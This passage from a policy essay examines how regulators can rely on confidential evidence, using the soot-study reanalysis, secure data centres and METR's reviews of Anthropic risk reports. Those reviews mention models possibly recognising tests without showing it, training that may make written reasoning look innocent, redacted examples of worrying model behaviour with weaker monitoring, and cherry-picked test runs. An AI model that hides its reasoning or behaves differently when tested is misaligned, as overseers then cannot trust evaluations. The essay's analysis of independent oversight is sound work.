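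The developer could not sue the agency for breaching the order. It could use the order's internal complaint process, and it could argue in court that the agency had ignored its own stated standards without explanation. That argument might help, but it would be much stronger if the agency had written those standards into a binding regulation.

A fuller summary or confidential access for experts would help the agency show that it had been as transparent as it could be. The order's own procedure does not include private inspection by a judge.

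The order could matter more before any regulation exists. An appointee who opposed restricting the model could discount the test because its logs were not public. Supporters of regulation would then have to challenge a refusal to act. They could cite the airline-seat case, but courts review such refusals very deferentially.

### The same regulation under a copy of the EPA's 2021 rule

An exact copy of the EPA's rule would not affect the hospital test, because that rule covered only dose-response data. Suppose the agency adapts the rule to cover the test results that determine which models it restricts, and the AI law authorises this, so the adapted rule doesn't fail for the reason the EPA's did.

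The agency could use the test as background evidence of danger without giving it less weight. But if it used the score to set the threshold for restriction, then without an exemption it could give the test full weight only if outside experts had access to the logs "in a manner sufficient for independent validation", the EPA rule's wording as quoted by the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program.

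Even a detailed summary would not meet that standard, nor would a judge's private reading of the logs. A protective order would help only if it gave qualified experts enough access to check the analysis. If the agency took "validation" to mean rerunning the test, the experts would also need the model. The developer could then keep the test from getting full weight by refusing to supply the model.

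The rule would also let the developer argue that the agency had given a closed test too much weight, since courts generally make agencies follow their own binding regulations. The agency might reply that other evidence, such as published tests or reports of real attacks, supported the same threshold. If that evidence showed only that AI can help hackers, it might justify some restriction but not the one the agency chose.

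### If Congress writes the evidence rule

Congress could write the same preference for open data into the AI law. The agency would then clearly have authority to adopt it, and a later administration could not repeal it without Congress. The agency head could grant only the exemptions that Congress allowed.

Under a strict exclusion, like the one in the Secret Science bill, the agency could not cite the hospital test at all. To get the test excluded, the developer would only have to show that the logs were not public. A judge who read the logs privately might be convinced that the model was dangerous, but could not use them to uphold the regulation. If the remaining evidence was too weak, the agency would lose.

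Congress could also make secret evidence easier to use. The law on designating foreign terrorist organisations, for example, lets the government give judges classified information privately. An AI law could let the agency rely on sealed evaluations and specify who may examine them. Congress can change the duty to disclose studies for comment, which courts derive from a statute, but not the constitutional right to due process that Ralls relied on. That right is most useful to a company the government has singled out, because people affected by a general regulation usually have no constitutional right to an individual hearing.

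### How the European Union differs

In the European Union, confidential evidence from companies is a normal basis for enforcement. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. It can also test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials must protect trade secrets but may use them as evidence.

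Before the Commission acts, the developer can dispute its findings, normally with at least ten working days to respond. The developer can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase a fine. It may argue that the Commission misread the evidence, gave inadequate reasons or demanded more than the law allows. It can object to the publication of its secrets, and it has a general right to see the Commission's file, but not other companies' business secrets.

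EU courts also have a method for handling evidence that the affected person can't see. In the *Kadi* case (2013), about sanctions on a suspected supporter of terrorism, the EU's highest court held that judges must ignore evidence that the authorities withhold from the court. If judges can see the evidence but the affected person can't for security reasons, the judges may consider whether a summary would be enough. They must then decide whether the person's inability to answer the evidence makes it less convincing.

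If EU courts applied this approach to the hospital test, they could uphold a restriction without making the logs public, but they might give the test less weight if the developer's experts had been unable to examine it. This is an inference from a sanctions case. The developer would be in a better position than outsiders, because EU law does not give the public a general right to comment before the Commission restricts a particular model.

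## Can non-public evidence be checked without being published?

People can check data they have promised to keep confidential, and a regulator can then rely on their published findings. The fullest example is a reanalysis of the two soot studies that manufacturers attacked in 1997. AI companies have recently let outside evaluators do similar checks, but largely on terms the companies set.

### The soot reanalysis

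In 1997 Harvard asked the Health Effects Institute, a non-profit research organisation, to arrange an independent check of the Six Cities study. The American Cancer Society agreed to open its data to the check too. The institute gets about half of its core funding from the EPA and about half from makers of cars and engines, so both sides of the dispute were paying for the work.

The institute appointed a panel of outside experts, chaired by Arthur Upton, a former director of the National Cancer Institute. The panel, rather than either side, selected the analysts through a competition and oversaw their work. Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa led the winning team. Another panel reviewed the results before the institute published them in July 2000. The original researchers supplied data and answered questions but did not control the conclusions.

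Krewski's team saw individual participants' records on condition that it kept them confidential. It first audited the data by comparing a sample of the computer files with the original questionnaires and death certificates. Sampling works well for this because if more than 1.2% of a study's records were wrong, an auditor who checked 250 of them at random would have more than a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

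The files were generally accurate, but the team found a programming error that had ended the follow-up of some Six Cities participants too early, losing about 1% of the total observation time. The main results barely changed when the team recalculated them.

| Death rate in the most polluted places, relative to the least polluted | Original | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Six Cities | 1.26 | 1.28 |
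| Cancer Society | 1.17 | 1.18 |

The team then tried other statistical methods and added factors the original researchers had left out. The link between fine particles and deaths survived most of these tests, but it was much weaker among people with more education. In the Cancer Society data, deaths also rose with sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal and oil, and accounting for it weakened the link with particles. Opponents of the EPA's limits could use these findings, which nobody could have produced without the confidential records.

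The reanalysis could not prove that particles caused the deaths. It followed the same people as the original studies, so an unmeasured difference between dirty and clean cities could have misled Krewski's team as well. It also did not satisfy critics who wanted to examine the data themselves, and a House committee was still issuing subpoenas for the data in 2013. In 2017 the epidemiologist James Enstrom, who had an early version of the Cancer Society data, reported that they showed no significant link between fine particles and deaths. Pope, Krewski and others replied that his analysis had serious weaknesses and that larger analyses of the same group had repeatedly found the link.

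The check also came late. The EPA had set its limits three years before the institute published.

### Secure data centres

The Health Effects Institute arranged access for a single dispute, but a secure data centre provides the same kind of access permanently. The US Census Bureau and other agencies run a network of these centres, the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, mostly at universities. A researcher proposes a project, passes a background check and swears to keep the records confidential, on penalty of up to five years in prison. The researcher then works on a restricted computer and can't take files away. Staff check every table for details that might identify someone before releasing it.

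Rival researchers can apply for the same data and test each other's work, which the soot reanalysis did not allow. But approval can take months. A project that uses confidential census records must also benefit the Census Bureau's own programmes, so a company that only wants to attack a study may not qualify. The centres hold only what agencies have deposited in them. Columbia's chlorpyrifos records would have been available this way only if Columbia had agreed to hand them over.

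An AI model would be harder to deposit, because running a large one takes expensive hardware and its weights are among a company's most valuable secrets. Evaluators have mostly gone to the company instead. This is a form of structured access, in which chosen outsiders examine a model or its data under agreed conditions.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The non-profit evaluator METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, documents in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the first of these and a trial run, considered whether the company's models might take harmful actions on their own that contributed to a later catastrophe, and put the risk at very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and one by METR.

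METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the non-public material that Anthropic shared:

- the full report, before redaction
- a draft of Anthropic's internal review
- samples of data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour
- the internal evidence behind a decision that one model, Claude Opus 4, had not reached a danger threshold
- written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with staff.

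One of those questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. METR had asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. METR then asked for details, which a reader of the public version could not have known to do. The company looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

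METR still had to take some things on trust, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model, which it could not directly verify. To check the company's answers, METR got permission to interview employees who had not seen them, but it had spoken to only one by the time it published. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

Anthropic decided what to redact from its own report and asked METR to comment publicly on its choices. METR found the redactions small and on balance justified. It recommended that Anthropic summarise the redacted information about differences between models, and Anthropic added some of it. Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement, and made no changes.

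METR agreed that the risk was very low, and its main disagreements were about confidence. For example, it thought that the model might recognise a test without showing it, and that Anthropic's tests therefore proved less than the company believed. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor, partly because Anthropic had changed its report in response. These changes improved the report, but the published review shows fewer faults than METR found.

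In early 2026 METR reviewed two reports on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, one of them about sabotage. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and again doubted whether the tests would catch subtle misbehaviour. It had seen an unredacted report and also drew on its own measurements of the model. But it said that part of its confidence came from the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

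The other report argued that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and its questions, and noticed that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR judged the report's evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed only because other evidence had appeared since, including its own tests.

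### The October 2026 review

The next review was even more critical. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of 15 July 2026. Misalignment means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The three METR researchers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither.

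They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They did not think the report's methods could confidently rule out a high risk, because those methods might have missed one. One test was a poor proxy for the ability it was meant to measure, and real incidents had since undermined part of the argument that a certain kind of misbehaviour was unlikely.

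According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic's internal report contained examples, redacted from the public version, of worrying behaviour by models and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR's reviewers thought that two of the risks were higher, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items.

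The reviewers therefore found that a redaction had made a product look safer. Outsiders couldn't have known that from the public report. But readers had to accept the finding without seeing the examples, and if a developer disagreed with it, nobody could easily prove the developer wrong in public.

### Deeper access, with more removed

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR employees nearly the same access as its own risk staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company instead wants evaluators to see the information and publish reasoned conclusions.

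春夏冬 reports that the six members of the METR team have company hardware, office space and internal tools. They can watch how the company trains its models, whereas earlier reviewers mostly read about it. They don't see customer data, legally privileged documents or, normally, the models' internal design. Anthropic says that details of a model's design would do a lot of damage if they leaked but seldom matter for judging risk. It compares the team to bank examiners, who also work with several competing firms. The rest of METR may not see what the team learns.

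Anthropic has divided its evaluators into three tiers.

| Tier | What evaluators see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What Anthropic chooses to provide for a narrow question | What Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More than in tier 1 | Anything, except details in agreed categories that Anthropic asks them to remove |
| 3 (METR's embedded team) | Roughly what an employee sees | The same as in tier 2 |

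Anthropic has the final say on whether a detail falls into one of the agreed categories, but evaluators in tiers 2 and 3 may say publicly whether they think a redaction was justified. That makes it harder for a company to hide bad news by calling it a trade secret, since readers can learn that the evaluator objected.

METR had deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was withholding confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, along with a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

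The companion document was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic had a good reason for the redactions. If AI is speeding up AI research, a detailed account of how would help rivals do the same, which many people who worry about AI don't want. But METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to combine it. A second opinion would help most with evidence like that, but outsiders can't give one because they can't see it.

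Other arrangements depend less on one company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, none of the four had redacted anything that mattered to its conclusions. A regulator could ask every evaluator for a similar statement, which would reveal almost nothing confidential.

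### How to grade an audit

"Independently reviewed" can mean that someone spent a week reading a report or a year inside a company. Researchers have proposed two scales to distinguish such reviews.

In January 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the most advanced developers. They range from an audit of particular systems over a limited time to continuous checking that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. All four assume that auditors see non-public information. METR's reviews of single reports fall near the bottom of such a scale, since they covered a fixed period and relied heavily on the company's honesty. An embedded team is closer to continuous checking, but it still falls well short of the highest level if the company can ask it to leave.

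The same month, Jacob Charnock and colleagues published a taxonomy of access for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. They define three levels of access based on three factors that people often treat as one: how deeply evaluators can access the model, how much the company tells them about it, and how much time they have.

| Level | Access to the model | Information |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | "Black box": evaluators send prompts and read the answers | Minimal |
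| AL2 | "Grey box": partial access beyond that | Substantial |
| AL3 | "White box": evaluators can examine the weights and internal workings | Comprehensive |

Evaluators with more access are less likely to miss a dangerous ability because they had too little time or couldn't get past the model's safeguards. More access also raises the risk of a leak and takes up more of the company's time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators but doesn't define the term, and officials could cite these levels when deciding what it means.

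The two scales measure different things. An evaluator could have the weights for a week and learn a lot about one model but nothing about how the company decides what to release. METR relied solely on Anthropic's internal report for its October review, so it could judge the company's argument better than it could check the company's facts. A regulator needs both scales to judge how far to trust a result.

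### A test in a sealed computer

Technical methods can remove some of the need for trust. One uses a secure enclave, a part of a computer chip that keeps data encrypted even from the machine's owner. For example, if a government institute has a secret test of hacking skill and a company has a secret model, an enclave could let them run the test on the model without either side showing the other what it has.

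1. The company computes a hash of its model and publishes it. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing the file in any way would change the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. The institute does the same with its test.

2. They agree on a small program that will run the test on the model, count the successes and output only the total. Both sides read the program.

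3. The enclave loads the program. The chip then signs a statement, called an attestation, that it is genuine and is running exactly that program.

4. Each side checks the attestation and sends its file in encrypted form, with a key that only the enclave can use.

5. The program confirms that both files match their published hashes and runs the test. It outputs, say, "18 of 20", along with the two hashes and a signature.

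6. Anyone, including a judge, can check the signature.

If the hardware works as promised, this proves that a particular model scored 18 out of 20 on a particular test, without anyone having to publish the weights or the test. The company can't have swapped in a weaker model after publishing the hash, and the institute can't have changed the questions or invented the score.

Running a test in a secure enclave doesn't prove that the company's customers, or its own staff, use the model that was tested. Someone would have to check the live system for that. It also doesn't show that the test measures danger, that the model performed as well as it could, or that the score was due to skill instead of cheating. An expert would have to read the logs to find out, and the program is designed not to release them. Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken into secure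 enclaves before.

The company might also run the test many times and publish only the result it likes. Suppose a model succeeds at half of all attempts, and the company wants to show no more than 2 successes in 10. A single run of ten attempts would give that result about 5% of the time. If the company secretly does 20 runs and picks one, its chance rises to about 68%. A public count of runs, or a duty to announce each test beforehand, would address this. European food law already requires companies to give notice of their studies for much the same reason.

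Another method, the zero-knowledge proof, lets someone prove mathematically that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. It needs less trust in hardware, but for a large model it is still far slower than running the test. It also leaves open what the test means.

### What a regulator could rely on

| Arrangement | Independence | Depth of access | Right to publish | Value to a regulator or court |
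|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soot reanalysis | High: an outside panel chose the analysts, and the EPA and industry shared the cost | Individual records and samples of the original documents | Full methods and results, but not the records | High |
| Secure data centre | High, once an agency has approved the project | A whole dataset, usually without names | Results, after a check for identifying details | High, and the other side's experts can apply too |
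| METR's October 2026 review | Moderate: Anthropic commissioned it and could veto it | An internal report | Depended on Anthropic, which changed nothing | Good for finding weak arguments, poor for confirming safety |
| METR's embedded team | Moderate: no veto, but Anthropic admits it voluntarily | Close to an employee's | Conclusions, and evidence outside the agreed categories | Depends on how much evidence survives redaction |
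| Sealed test | Depends on who wrote the test | One model, through one test | The score | High for the score, low for what it means |

These ratings are judgments, and courts haven't tested most of them on AI. An agency that cited a METR report without having seen the company's files probably wouldn't have to produce them, just as the EPA didn't have to produce the raw data on soot. If an agency restricted a model because of METR's view that a threshold had plausibly been crossed, the developer would ask what that view was based on. A judge might not be sympathetic if the developer complained about gaps in the public answer, because the developer itself had created them. An outsider challenging a decision *not* to restrict the model would have a better complaint.

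A sealed test would help most with a narrow dispute about whether an agency had reported a score correctly, but most disputes in court have been about how to interpret the numbers.

### Consent, capture and trust

A company can withdraw access from an evaluator that works by invitation. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't opt out of its regulator. Staffing is also a problem, since METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, and Anthropic has thousands.

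Gyges' most serious charge is that METR is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, worth millions of dollars by Gyges' estimate. Holden Karnofsky, who co-wrote the 2025 risk report that METR reviewed, used to run the foundation that funded METR's parent organisation. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

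An accountant with ties like these would probably have to decline the audit. But METR's record doesn't look like that of a captured reviewer. It said that one Anthropic report failed to support its conclusion, and that another had hidden material that made the risk look lower. Still, METR agreed with Anthropic in all of these reviews that the risk was low, though that may be because it was low. Outsiders won't have a good test of METR's independence until it reaches a conclusion that would prevent Anthropic from launching a product.

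Evaluators still depend financially on the company they evaluate if it pays them openly. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially, yet it is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluation work, according to 春夏冬. The company would prefer the money to come from a fund with several contributors or from the government, but neither source of funding exists yet. The Health Effects Institute shows that such a fund can work, and that a company's money does less harm when its opponents pay half and someone else picks the analysts.

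Government evaluators would have legal authority and wouldn't depend on a company's goodwill to pay their staff, but a government can classify what they find.

Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk of "verifying" safety claims, because companies' claims are too vague to verify or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. She thinks evaluators should work like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other companies could copy what works and scientists with different incentives could join in. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, she adds, nobody can tell whether the investigation was good or just friendly to the company.

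She acknowledges that her own standard has limits. METR's report on the break-in at Hugging Face described its methods but did not include its prompts or code. Readers also have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but she doesn't want them to have to trust the evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions. The soot reanalysis largely met that aim, because readers could see every model that Krewski's team had tried and argue about the choices. METR's November assessment could not meet it, because most of its best evidence had been removed.

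Cotra makes a strong case for publishing more, but it doesn't support ignoring evidence that can't be published. In the October review, a confidential check revealed a problem that a public-data rule would have left hidden.

### Writing verification into a standard

A legislature could draft an evidence standard that gives a study full weight if its data are public, or if a qualified outsider has checked the data and published the results of the check. The EPA's 2021 rule partly did this by accepting restricted access for experts. But it let the Administrator disregard an earlier reanalysis, so even a study that had passed the most careful check of its kind was not guaranteed full weight.

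A better-drafted standard would make the result automatic once the check met certain conditions:

- The regulator or a neutral panel chooses the verifier, who has no financial stake in the outcome.
- The verifier sees what the holder's own analysts saw, including unfavourable results, and either reruns the main analysis or audits a sample of the records.
- The verifier publishes the methods, the conclusions and a statement of whether any redaction affected them.
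- The full evidence goes under seal to a court if someone sues.

The standard should cover reassuring evidence too. If a developer published eight reassuring tests and withheld two alarming ones, a verifier required to see all ten would report the withheld two. The regulator could disregard the eight until it had that report.

Verification costs money. A team of six, at an illustrative $500,000 a person including equipment and overheads, would cost $3 million a year for each developer, or $30 million for ten. That is small next to the industry's spending. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation and related safety work. A university with one old health study would find verification much harder to afford. If researchers had to pay for their own, the standard would favour companies, so the regulator should pay when it wants to use an academic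 study, perhaps from a levy on the industry it regulates.

Finding enough time for an audit would be harder. The soot reanalysis took three years, and METR's first review of Anthropic took about ten weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only about four months after GPT-5.6 Sol, so an audit as thorough as Krewski's would describe a model that the company had long since replaced. Regulators would have to accept quicker and shallower checks, or check the company's methods once and then only sample its results.

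Verification would also leave critics whom nobody appoints with only the published conclusions to argue with, as Enstrom's successors would have been if he hadn't had his own copy of the data. There are few qualified evaluators, so the same handful might judge every company. Some consent forms from old health studies don't allow even a sworn outsider to see participants' records.

The drafters would therefore have to decide how to treat a study that nobody has checked. If it gets no weight, the standard is still a public-data rule, with an exception for those who can afford verification, and a company could block an inconvenient study by refusing access to a verifier. If an unchecked study keeps whatever weight its methods deserve, verification can only add to that weight, and the regulator can treat a company's refusal as suspicious. If a hospital can't open its records because of a promise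 to its patients, its study would lose no weight.
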